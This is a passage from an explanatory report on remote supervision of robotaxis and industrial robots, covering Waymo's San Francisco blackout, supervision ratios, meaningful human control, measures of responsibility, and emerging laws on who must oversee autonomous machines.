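| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? |
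|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not published | Not published | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not published | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | No |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from the Philippines | Not published | No, apart from a 2 mph tool to clear a fast road |
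| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | No |

Waymo told Markey that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla wrote to Markey that its staff take direct control only after everything else has failed, and only if the car's software grants access.

Delay is a serious problem for remote driving, because the driver sees the road as it was a moment ago and the car responds a moment later. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that study, by Neumeier and colleagues (2019), 28 people drove a simulator with added delays, and their driving was already worse at about 300 milliseconds. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time.

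The office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote advice. Advice is less sensitive to delay because a person takes much longer to read and answer a question than the signal takes to travel. Waymo says it answers requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, of which the round trip to a US centre takes about 0.3 seconds. In the valve example, transmission took one of the 25 seconds. The number of people available to answer matters much more than the speed of the link, and the companies disclosed least about that number.

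None of the seven companies would reveal how often their vehicles request help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number means little because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These figures show that the kind of help has changed, but they don't show how much help the cars need.

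The companies' main defence is that the vehicle makes the final decision. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, adds that an Aurora driverless truck should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers it. This is the right design, and it would make the time budget for advice nearly irrelevant. But it depends on the software recognising bad advice, which Waymo's car failed to do in Austin. Markey's office points out that the vehicle must also be able to reach a safe place without guidance.

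Working conditions vary between companies, as delays do. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work and keeps shifts under eight hours. Staff who answer occasional questions may tire differently from Mackworth's volunteers, so his half-hour finding may not apply to either company. But a regulator could reasonably ask Aurora how accurate its staff are in the twelfth hour of a shift.

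### How many vehicles one person can help

The supervision ratio is the number of robots per supervisor on duty. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent.

Dividing 3,000 cars by 70 agents gives about 43 cars per agent, but some of the cars are parked or charging at any moment, and some of the agents belong to a team that handles crashes and emergency services. Each agent answers a request and then returns to a common pool, rather than watching particular cars. The pumping-station supervisor, by contrast, is responsible for the same eight robots all night. So 43 cars per agent isn't necessarily riskier than eight robots per supervisor. The risk depends on how often the machines request help and how long each request takes to answer.

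The number of agents needed is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each one takes, in hours. Waymo has published neither figure, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, each requests help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. That is 90,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to occupy 25 agents full time. With 70 agents on duty, almost every request would be answered without a wait.

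If each car asks for help three times an hour, 75 agents are needed. The 70 on duty can answer 8,400 requests an hour, but 9,000 arrive, so the backlog grows by 600 an hour. After one hour, a car that asks for help waits more than four minutes, and after two hours, almost nine. A small shortage of staff can therefore turn a wait of seconds into one of minutes, and the wait keeps growing until the cars ask less often or more agents arrive.

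The real situation would probably be worse, because a backlog can lead to more requests. A car that waits four minutes at a junction blocks the cars behind it, and some of those may then request help too.

By the same arithmetic, if Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and keeps 70 agents, each car can send a request for help only about once every 2.4 hours on average. Waymo reports that requests per mile are falling, so this may be achievable on an ordinary day. But the average doesn't account for many cars sending requests at the same moment for the same reason.

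Researchers use a simple estimate called fan-out for a supervisor with a fixed group of robots. If a robot can work alone for a time N and then needs attention for a time A, one person can serve at most N/A + 1 robots. For a pumping-station robot that works alone for 21 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the limit is 21/3 + 1 = 8, which is the number each supervisor has. The supervisor would have no spare time during the shift, and the formula assumes that no two robots need attention at the same time.

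Robots won't need help one at a time, so some will have to wait, and the supervisor also needs time to work out what each robot has been doing. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) included these delays when they modelled one person controlling several drones. Their estimates of how many drones the person could control fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators were slow to notice that a drone needed them. A reduction that large would cut the number of robots per supervisor at the pumping station from eight to two or three.

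### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes, however, a car would first send a remote agent a request to confirm that it could go, and wait at the junction for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company had adopted these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

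For several hours they seemed to work in this one. Then, at about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stayed where they were, in traffic that was already disordered. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to depots.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer during those eleven hours. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move the car. An account of a later hearing by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly describes these stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The stops include ordinary delays, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle, so the total overstates how many cars were stuck at dark traffic lights.

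At a conference before the commission on 9 January, Waymo's representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed that the number of stops was confidential, but published it three weeks later.

The city's emergency services gave a fuller account in February, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In three of them a Waymo car got in the way of the fire department:

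- At the burning substation, firefighters had to stop and move a car to make room for more engines.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car completely blocked Grant Avenue while a fire engine was trying to reach a fire nearby.

The dispatchers who tried to have these cars moved also had to wait. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. they called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile the city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

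SFMTA notes limits to what these numbers can prove. City staff kept the records to run emergency services, not to study robotaxis, and had little time to write things down that night, so the true number of incidents was probably higher. But it is hard to separate the delays Waymo's cars caused from those the blackout would have caused anyway.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended the service. Suspending the service stops new trips, but the cars already on the road still have to get past the dark traffic lights to reach a depot or parking space.

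### Explaining the backlog

Waymo blames a sudden concentration of requests. That is plausible, but the total work does not look overwhelming. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. If they had asked for help at every one, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the answers would have taken about 58 hours in total, or about 50 minutes for each of 70 agents.

The calculation is rough, because the 30 seconds are invented, the figure of 70 agents dates from two months later and those agents were also serving other cities. But it suggests that the volume of requests was not the only problem. The requests may have arrived almost all at once, stuck cars may have sent repeated requests, or each answer may have taken much longer than usual. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the system sends each request only to an agent certified for that kind of task, so some agents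 could also have been idle while others had a long queue. Waymo did not give the number of requests or the waiting times in its filing, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

Soon after the event, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the system for sorting and assigning requests for help might be at fault. He had seen poor queue management elsewhere in the industry, and he noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. When cars block each other, answering requests in the order they arrive can waste time, because the first car in the queue may be unable to move until an agent has helped the fifth.

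Smith also considered lost phone connections as an explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo did not mention lost connections in its filing, and most of the stopped cars eventually continued by themselves. If the network had failed completely, extra agents would not have helped.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports him, since the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do and the company did not reduce the demand for help until its agents had been falling behind for almost an hour. But the design also deserves some of the criticism, because waiting at a junction for an answer is tolerable for a few seconds but a bad fallback when the answer takes many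 minutes. According to Smith, a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably counts as Level 3, which relies on a human fallback, and not Level 4.

This is also hard to reconcile with the companies' assurance that their vehicles don't need remote help to stay safe. The assurance held in the narrow sense that none of the stopped cars is known to have hit anyone, but the ambulance was 40 minutes late.

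### What has changed

Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. By then it had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, the company also told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritising problems. Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to vehicles in operation, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

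The blackout alert and the map marking should help in the next blackout, but they are less useful when something else stops the cars. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio district, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The mayor then asked the state for standards on driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Neither incident necessarily involved a shortage of remote agents,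 but in both, one event disabled many cars at once, and a supervision ratio calculated for an ordinary day does not allow for that.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after robotaxis have handled a blackout badly, regulators should demand proof that they would cope with an earthquake. San Francisco's agencies similarly want companies to write emergency plans, rehearse them with the city and update them as fleets grow.

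California has adopted rules that require driverless car companies to respond to emergency services' calls within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The Robot Report adds that when officials close off an emergency area, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The state can also restrict the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

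The 30-second rule is easy to check and probably cheap to meet. San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls in about five hours, which a few people assigned only to that line could have handled. Whether a company has directed its cars out of an area within two minutes is harder to judge, because it can send the instruction on time to a car that cannot move.

On 30 September the governor signed another law, Senate Bill 1246, which sets new emergency response requirements, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that cities will be able to impose penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and that companies must provide stronger operator support from 2028. A delay like the ambulance's would probably exceed the limit,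 but a company could still block an ambulance for 25 minutes, a long wait in an emergency, without breaking the law.

### Eight robots calling at once

Something similar to the blackout could happen at the pumping station. If the lights fail and the pump hall drops below the robots' approved minimum light level, all eight robots are outside their operating limits at once, and each one calls the supervisor.

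If the supervisor needs 17 seconds for each call, as in the valve example, the last robot waits two minutes. If each call takes three minutes, it waits 21 minutes. The company can't hire seven more supervisors for a rare event, so the wait has to be harmless. A robot should call for help only from a position it can hold for at least half an hour, which rules out stopping on a staircase, in a doorway or with a valve half closed.

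The control-room software should also rank calls by how soon harm could follow. A robot with its gripper on a sampling tap may need help within a minute, while one parked in a bay can wait until morning. If calls appear in the order they arrive, the supervisor may spend the first three minutes on the parked robot.

Having fewer robots at work also shortens the queue. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors the workload of its remote staff and makes fewer robotaxis available when the staff are too busy. The water company could use a simpler rule, under which any robot without an urgent task walks to its bay as soon as two calls are waiting.

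An unannounced drill would test all of this. An inspector sends eight simulated calls within ten seconds, one of them about a valve, and records when the supervisor answers each call and where each robot waits. The station passes if the supervisor answers the valve call first and no robot waits on a staircase or in front of an exit. The inspector should hold the drill near the end of a night shift, with only one supervisor in the room.

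## Connecting human control to human responsibility

A supervisor who answers the valve call last fails that drill but may not be to blame. If the software listed the calls in order of arrival and didn't mention the valve, even a careful supervisor could easily have taken the wrong call first. Before the water company makes someone responsible for a robot, it needs a way to decide whether that person has enough control over it.

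It is reasonable to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had the authority, ability, information and time to affect it. This principle limits the duties a company may give someone beforehand and the blame others may place on them afterwards. It does not limit compensation or excuse a witness from explaining what happened.

### Matching responsibility to control

Part of the principle comes from research on cars that share the driving with a person. In 2012, Flemisch and colleagues proposed an ordering that Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, apply to AI systems in general:

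responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Authority is what a person is allowed to do, and ability is what they can do with their skills, tools and time. Responsibility has no unit, so the symbols compare lists of tasks. A person should be responsible only for what they are allowed to control, and should be allowed to control only what they are able to control. If the pumping-station supervisor has to ask a shift manager before stopping a robot, their responsibility for the robot exceeds their authority. If they are allowed to stop any robot but the radio doesn't reach the pump hall, their authority exceeds their ability.

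Engineers sometimes deliberately break this ordering. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, the car took over in an emergency if the driver would have reacted too slowly. The law required that the driver could still override the car, so the driver had authority over something they could no longer control. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether a human must have the final say depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited. At the pumping station, their argument supports an arm lock that the supervisor cannot override from the control room while the pump is running. A technician standing at the valve could have an override key, because they can hear whether the pump is on.

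The other part comes from research on what makes oversight work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that its main purpose is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only under four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can do something that makes a real difference.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the system, the risk and the effects of intervening.
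- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires attention and a sound state of mind.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do the job properly.

On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, whatever their intentions. A supervisor who sees the danger and could stop the robot but doesn't care enough to act is ineffective but fully responsible, whereas one whose stop button is broken is ineffective but not responsible. Checking whether a human safeguard works is therefore also a good way to check whether it would be fair to blame the human.

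The linking principle divides causal power into authority and ability because different people at a company usually provide them. For example, a manager grants permission, and an engineer makes the stop button work. Ability includes self-control. Sterz and colleagues say time pressure can undermine both knowledge and causal power, but the principle should list time separately because a company can measure it in seconds. The principle leaves out good intentions because lacking them should not excuse anyone.

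Sterz and colleagues also distinguish options that don't really exist, such as a stop button that isn't connected to anything, from real options that are merely unattractive. Stopping a robot is a real option even if a technician must then drive forty minutes to restart it. A supervisor who let a dangerous movement continue to save the technician a drive would be responsible for that decision, although the company would share the responsibility for making the safe choice so inconvenient. Overseers who have to write a report whenever they overrule the system may likewise accept its decisions when they cannot easily explain their doubts.

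### Testing the principle on four people

The table below applies the principle to people from the earlier cases. The pumping station times are the illustrative ones from the valve example.

| Person | Authority | Ability | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, as the valve closed | Could order a stop | Had a working link and controls | None before the pressure alarm | Needed 25 seconds and had 20 |
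| Integrator's engineer, months earlier | Chose which valves the software could reach | Could have removed this valve | Could have learned from tests that the robot mistakes harmless water for leaks | Months |
| Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe | Had the job of taking over | Had brakes and a steering wheel | Available to a driver watching the road | Probably enough |
| Remote agent in Austin | Could only advise | Could answer the car's question | Unknown | Probably seconds |

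The supervisor lacked information and time, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the burst joint. The engineer met all four conditions. Vasquez probably met them too, although this does not absolve Uber. The agent in Austin had no authority over the software's decision to drive on, so they should be held responsible at most for giving the wrong answer.

Two inspectors would probably agree about authority and time, because they could read the company's rules and use a stopwatch. They might disagree about information, because a company could put forty readings on a screen and claim that the supervisor knew everything. A better test is to run a drill and ask supervisors what the pump is doing. If most trained supervisors can't answer correctly, the information wasn't available in any useful sense.

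People's own sense of responsibility seems to depend on similar conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI system in a scenario involving a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those with a choice. This suggests that supervisors may feel less responsible when their company gives them no real choice, though it doesn't prove that the principle is fair.

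### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to connect control with responsibility is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted more than a person somewhere in the process. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, explains that someone can be present and influence parts of a system without affecting the parts that matter most ethically. The pumping-station supervisor, for example, could watch the robot and send it elsewhere, but could not change which valves its software could reach.

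In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand how it works and the moral significance of its effects.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain tracking with a mercury thermometer. The column rises and falls with the temperature, but doesn't move when only the humidity changes. The robot should change its behaviour when, and only when, a relevant reason changes. The relevant reasons on the night of the accident were whether a pipe was leaking and whether closing the valve would hurt someone, but the robot responded to water on the floor.

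An inspector could test whether the robot tracks human reasons by changing one fact at a time. The robot should ask to close a valve when there is a leak and the pump is off, but not when the pump is running or the water is only condensation. Repainting the wall should make no difference. The test requires someone to have listed the relevant reasons, but tracking doesn't determine whose reasons belong on the list or which should prevail. During a leak, for example, the water company wants to limit the damage, a hospital downstream wants its supply to continue, and a technician beside the pipe wants the pressure to stay steady.

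Tracing would have exposed a problem at the station before the accident. The integrator's engineer knew that the software could reach the valve, and the water company's engineers knew about pressure surges, but there may have been nobody who knew both. If so, the tracing condition was not met. The water company could require one named engineer to review the list of valves with both firms, and test that engineer with questions such as "What happens if valve 14 closes while the pump is running?"

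The tracing condition is easy to satisfy on paper because it requires only one person, and that person might be a designer who fully understood the system but has since left the company.

### Four properties of a controllable system

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. The table applies them to the pumping-station robot.

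| Property | What the robot would need | What an inspector could check | What remains too vague to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral limits on where and how the system operates | A list of things it could do but should not, such as filming staff on a break | Whether the list exists and the robot keeps to it | Whether the list is complete and fair |
| Compatible human and machine representations of the situation | Agreement between supervisor and robot about who is in control | The supervisor's account during a drill, compared with the log | How much agreement is enough, and about what |
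| Human ability and authority that match responsibility | A supervisor who may stop the robot and can do so in time | Permissions, stop commands and response times | Whether the supervisor stays attentive on a quiet night |
| Explicit links between the machine's actions and people aware of their responsibility | A named person who allowed each kind of valve movement | Whether someone can quickly find the name for a given movement | Whether that person understood what they were allowing |

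The property about representations covers a common and dangerous misunderstanding in which the person believes the machine is in control while its software is set to wait for the person. For example, a robot could stand at a valve waiting for approval while its supervisor assumes it is dealing with the leak. An inspector can test for this by pausing a practice drill, asking the supervisor which robots are waiting for them, and counting the correct answers.

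Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it. An investigator should later be able to find the human decisions behind anything the system did. A signature helps the investigator, but doesn't show that the person who signed understood their responsibility.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for meaningful human control but not sufficient, because a system can have all four to some degree and still fall short. How much of each is enough depends on the case, so judging it requires what they call a "thorough qualitative and situated analysis". Two inspectors could each analyse the same system thoroughly and disagree, so the properties are more useful as design goals than as a pass-or-fail test.

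A system can also do something wrong while under meaningful human control. If the water company programmed its robots to cut off a hospital that was late with its bill, the robots would respond to the managers' reasons, and an investigator could trace every closed valve to a manager who understood the consequences. The control would make it easy to see whom to blame without protecting the patients.

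### From the supervisor to the regulator

Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher, tries to bring the competing versions of the idea together. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, proposes nine principles. They include tracking and tracing, and also call for:

- distinguishing people who are close to a system's operation from those who influence it at a distance;
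- examining the whole system, including how its parts interact;
- applying the idea both when designing a system and when evaluating it;
- improving the system and its users over time;
- involving a broad range of the people affected;
- making clear how human and machine share control;
- building in backups.

The framework based on these principles has three levels. For the pumping station, the innermost level contains the robot and its supervisor. The middle level contains the robot's maker, the model supplier, the integrator, whoever trains the supervisors, and the robot's surroundings. The outermost level contains the government, regulators and society. A company that mapped these levels would see that the supervisor, who has seconds to act, is only one of many people who influence what the robot does.

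However, the framework does not specify how much influence a person must have before they should answer for an outcome. For example, its diagram includes both the engineer who chose the valves and a customer who votes in a local election. Of the two original conditions, Calvert finds tracking harder to capture, because someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. For tracing in automated driving, Calvert and colleagues have proposed a score based on how far each person involved can exert control. Calvert says that work on measuring meaningful human control is still under way and tends to be specific to one field.

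Experience can weaken human control as well as improve it, which makes one of Calvert's assumptions doubtful. The framework treats experience as a way of improving control, because users learn what the machine can do and its software may learn too. But supervisors of reliable machines can become complacent with experience. A robot that changes its behaviour after each inspection may get better at finding leaks, but it may also start doing things that nobody decided it should do, which weakens tracing.

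### Counting the changes that would have mattered

Several researchers have tried to express responsibility as a number. They mostly measure causal responsibility, which is only one ingredient of blame.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter made the difference, because the candidate would have lost without that vote. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, yet the votes together caused the victory. Their measure is

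degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each supporter scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each scores 1/6. Anything that did not cause the outcome scores 0.

These scores need not add up to 1, because they are not shares. Suppose the maker, the integrator and the water company could each have fitted a lock that would have prevented the accident, and none of them did. Any one lock would have been enough, so the accident depended on each firm's omission, and each firm scores 1. Under this measure, a firm can't reduce its responsibility for the accident by pointing out that the other two could also have prevented it.

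The measure also shows how approval rules affect responsibility. If a valve closes when either of two supervisors approves, and both do, each scores 1/2, because the valve would have closed with the other's approval alone. If both must approve, each scores 1. A company that wants two people to take an approval seriously should therefore require both to approve, though each may still assume that the other has checked the pump.

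Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility by accounting for what the person knew before acting. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullets are equally likely to be in any rifle, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

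Suppose the integrator's engineer thought that giving the robot access to the valve had a 2% chance of causing a burst, and that the access would be decisive if it did. The engineer's degree of blame would be 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If proper tests would have shown a 30% chance, the degree of blame would be 0.30 by the standard of what the engineer should have known. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories use different standards of knowledge. For robots, the standard of what someone should have known is better, because otherwise a firm could reduce its blame by not testing.

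All these scores depend on what the analyst includes. The corroded joint also scores 1, since a sound one would have held. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal, since people are more inclined to treat something unusual as a cause. If old joints are common at the station, that could explain why investigators would look at the robot before the joint. The refinement still requires somebody to decide what counts as normal.

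### How much the automation leaves to the person

The measure in Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, concerns a person's average contribution over many decisions. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an event has possible results with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

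A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. When a person has the final say over a machine's recommendations, their responsibility is

H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

where Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is what actually happens. The score is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the recommendation is known. It is 0 if the recommendation settles everything and 1 if it makes no difference.

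Suppose the robot recommends closing a valve half the time and leaving it open the other half, and the supervisor reverses 10% of the recommendations at random. The valve still closes half the time, so H(Z) is 1. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 90% chance that the supervisor followed it and a 10% chance that they didn't:

H(Z given Y) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

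The supervisor scores 0.47 despite ignoring the pump, the pressure and the leak. The next table compares this supervisor with four others, assuming that 90% of the robot's recommendations are right and that its mistakes are equally common in both directions.

| What the supervisor does | Score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0 | 90% |
| Reverses 10% at random | 0.47 | 82% |
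| Reverses only the wrong 10% | 0.47 | 100% |
| Ignores the robot and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Reverses every recommendation | 0 | 10% |

A perfect supervisor gets the same score as one who intervenes at random and makes the results worse. A supervisor who decides by coin toss gets the highest score. One who always does the opposite of the robot's recommendation scores 0, because the recommendation still perfectly predicts what will happen.

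Douer and Meyer offer this as a measure of causal contribution, not of good judgement. In their worked example, an autonomous weapon, the operator is rational, knows how reliable the automation is and wants the best result, and so would not reverse decisions at random. But a water company would have to calculate the score from the records of real supervisors, who get tired and bored. Douer and Meyer also assume that behaviour follows the same pattern throughout, which is unlikely over a long night shift.

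The weapon example does not distinguish between an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only cancel it, because both have the final word and the model does not include time. For a valve that closes in four seconds, approval and cancellation offer very different protection, so the score would omit one of the most important facts about the supervisor's control.

The model is more useful for checking a company's claims of human control. Douer and Meyer find that a person's share of responsibility is often low even when they perform major functions, and conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can mislead. As the robot's recommendations improve, a sensible supervisor has less reason to reverse them, and the supervisor's responsibility score falls. A company that advertises human control over every valve should be able to explain what its supervisors contribute if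 they reverse one recommendation in a thousand.

### Narrowing someone else's options

A robot can also affect people by getting in their way. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) measures how much one agent's movement reduces the actions open to another. The paper tests the measure in a simulated grid where all agents move at the same time.

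As a simplified example, suppose a technician in a corridor can safely step forward, back, left or right, or stay still, as long as the robot keeps to its usual route. If the robot instead walks straight at the technician, only stepping back and stepping left are safe. The robot has then removed three of the five safe options, or 60%.

George and colleagues represent social norms as a set of prescribed moves, so the same movement can score differently under different rules. If people at the station had to make way for robots, walking straight ahead would be the prescribed move, and the robot would score zero on the simplified count. A company could therefore lower its robots' responsibility by writing rules that favour them.

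*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends the measure from movement between squares to continuous movement, which is how real robots move. It also shows how an agent could use the measure to choose its next action and how an analyst could use it afterwards. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) applies the measure to groups, which would suit a case where eight robots together block a corridor that none of them could block alone. The measure is well suited to collisions and blocked exits, but it is less useful for the valve accident, because the robot did not get in the technician's way.

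### Responsibility without direct control

The linking principle should apply to organisations as well as individuals, and should count everything that an organisation's staff knew and could have done. Otherwise, organisations could escape responsibility. At a large company, one employee may know about a fault, another may have the authority to fix it, and a third may have the time. The company as a whole then meets all four conditions, even though no single employee does.

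A company may also rightly answer for something that nobody in it controlled. The water company chose to use robots, saves money by using them, and can change how it uses them after an accident. These are good reasons for it to explain the accident and pay for the damage, even if it deserves no blame. But if only the company answers for the accident, each employee may assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. So each specific duty, such as keeping the list of permitted valves up to date, also needs a named person who meets the four conditions.

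Someone can meet the four conditions well before an accident, as the integrator's engineer did. This answers another objection, that the people with the most influence over a robot are often absent when something goes wrong. A supervisor who switched off an annoying alarm and later missed a warning lacked information when the valve closed, but met all four conditions when switching off the alarm.

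Looking back in time could make almost anyone responsible, including the designer of the robot's gripper. The information condition limits this, since the designer could not have known which valves the gripper would turn. Sometimes nobody will have met the conditions at any time, as in the cases that worry Matthias, and the principle then gives no reason to blame anyone. The principle is still useful before an accident, because if the company can't name anyone who meets the conditions for an action, it can take that action off the robot's list.

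Having control also doesn't make someone blameworthy. Suppose the supervisor had seen the valve closing in time to stop it, but instead stopped another robot from falling down a staircase onto a cleaner. Letting the valve close may have been the right choice. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, and accept that moral judgements need both. The supervisor should have to explain the decision, but may have a good reason for it.

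### Scores and token overseers

Sterz and colleagues mention the criticism that human oversight can serve merely to legitimise imperfect AI systems. Reducing human control to a numerical score could make this worse. A company whose supervisors approve everything might get a better score by telling them to reject one request in ten, whatever the request. A regulator who saw only a score of 0.47 might conclude that the supervisors had real influence, and a court might then blame one of them for an accident they could not have prevented.

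A better approach is to measure whether a supervisor's interventions help, by recording how often their reversals correct a mistake and how often they introduce one. In the earlier example, the supervisor who reversed 10% of recommendations at random would correct one mistake for every nine they introduced. Measuring nothing would not solve the problem, because a company can also hide a token overseer behind a vague phrase such as "human in the loop".

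A low score doesn't prove that a supervisor is a token overseer either, because one who checks everything and finds nothing wrong produces the same record as one who doesn't check. The fake requests described earlier can distinguish them, since a supervisor who is checking should reject those requests. If a company's supervisors regularly miss them, it should stop counting human approval as a safeguard for those valves, and it should not hold the supervisors responsible for the robot's mistakes until it has found out why they miss the fake requests.

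## Laws and standards that name who must be in control

The water company can choose to run such checks, but its customers have no guarantee that it will. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies have therefore started to specify who must be in control of an autonomous machine. Readers can compare their rules by asking whom they name, what that person must be able to do and how quickly, and what happens if the person can't do it.

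### Whom the rules name

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern AI systems that it classes as high-risk. For these systems, the Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider, which sells the system under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At the pumping station, the water company would be the deployer and the supervisor would oversee the robot. Of the other three firms, the robot's maker is the most likely provider, but the integrator could take on that role by changing what the robot is for.

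Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if each has a technical supervisor, an individual who can switch off the driving function and authorise manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have a driving licence and a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. The vehicle's keeper, usually a company, must make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties.

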